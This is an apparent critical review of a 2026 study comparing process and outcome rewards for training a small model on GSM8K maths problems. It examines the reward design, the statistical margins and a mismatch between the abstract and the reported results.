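GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares different rewards for training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on these problems. The version trained on "process" rewards got 63.7% of the 1,319 test problems right, and the version trained on outcome rewards got 53.8%. The researchers conclude that process supervision substantially improves both accuracy and reasoning quality.

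This claim about mechanism credits the gain to rewarding steps, so the key question is what information each reward could use. The outcome reward was 1 if the model's final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, a program compared the model's steps with the intermediate calculations in GSM8K's worked solution. The reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the worked solution.

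The process reward therefore used the intermediate results and number of steps from a correct solution, while the outcome reward used only the final answer. No human or AI judged whether the model's reasoning was valid. A sound step that took a different route could earn nothing, and a step with the expected intermediate result could earn the full reward even if its reasoning was wrong.

The name "process reward" is also slightly misleading. The program marked separate steps but combined the marks into one number for the whole attempt, so the reward didn't show which step had failed. In effect, the experiment compared partial credit with all-or-nothing marking.

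Partial credit could help the model learn from problems it rarely solves. The training method compared five attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above average. If all five final answers are wrong, every outcome reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, this happens in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases. Even when all five answers are wrong, the process reward can favour an attempt that got three calculations right over one that got none.

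A developer who has worked solutions could use them more simply, by training the model to imitate them. Without a comparison to that method, we don't know whether the process reward is a good use of the solutions. The untrained model's 33.1% isn't much help as a baseline. That model answered without writing out its reasoning, so some of each trained model's improvement over it may come from the written reasoning.

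The researchers graded final answers against an answer key and started both versions from the same model, so the fourth and fifth questions raise no serious problem. The sixth does, because accuracy doesn't show what happened to the reasoning. The last two columns come from a sample of 45 problems, and the researchers didn't report them for every version.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the worked solution |
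|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

The abstract says the process-only model had more valid steps than the outcome-only model and stayed closer to the length of the worked solutions. The paper's results contradict both statements. The process-only model's reasoning was valid about half as often, and its number of steps differed from the worked solution's by an average of 6.5, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model. The version with 90% process reward did have better reasoning than the outcome-only model, but 45 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

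With 1,319 test problems, the 10-point lead in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain it. But each version was trained only once, and Palandye and colleagues acknowledge this and call the difference indicative. The version with 10% process reward did 4.5 points worse than the one with none. They attribute this to conflicting signals, but it could also be ordinary variation between training runs. If repeated runs typically varied by about 3 points, a 4.5-point drop would be unsurprising, but a 10-point gap would still be fairly unlikely. The steady rise from 10% to 100% process reward also makes it less likely that the whole lead is due to chance.

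The result supports only the conclusion that, for a very small model on grade-school problems, partial credit for matching a worked solution probably leads to more right answers than a reward for the final answer alone. It doesn't show that process feedback improves reasoning, or that it is better than outcome feedback when both have the same information.

A fairer test would give both rewards access to the worked solution. One would give partial credit for each matching calculation, and the other would give a single mark only if every expected calculation appeared, similar to Lightman and colleagues' whole-solution marks. Several training runs with each reward would show whether partial credit helps. Adding the original outcome reward as a third condition would show how much of the 10-point lead came from access to the worked solution.
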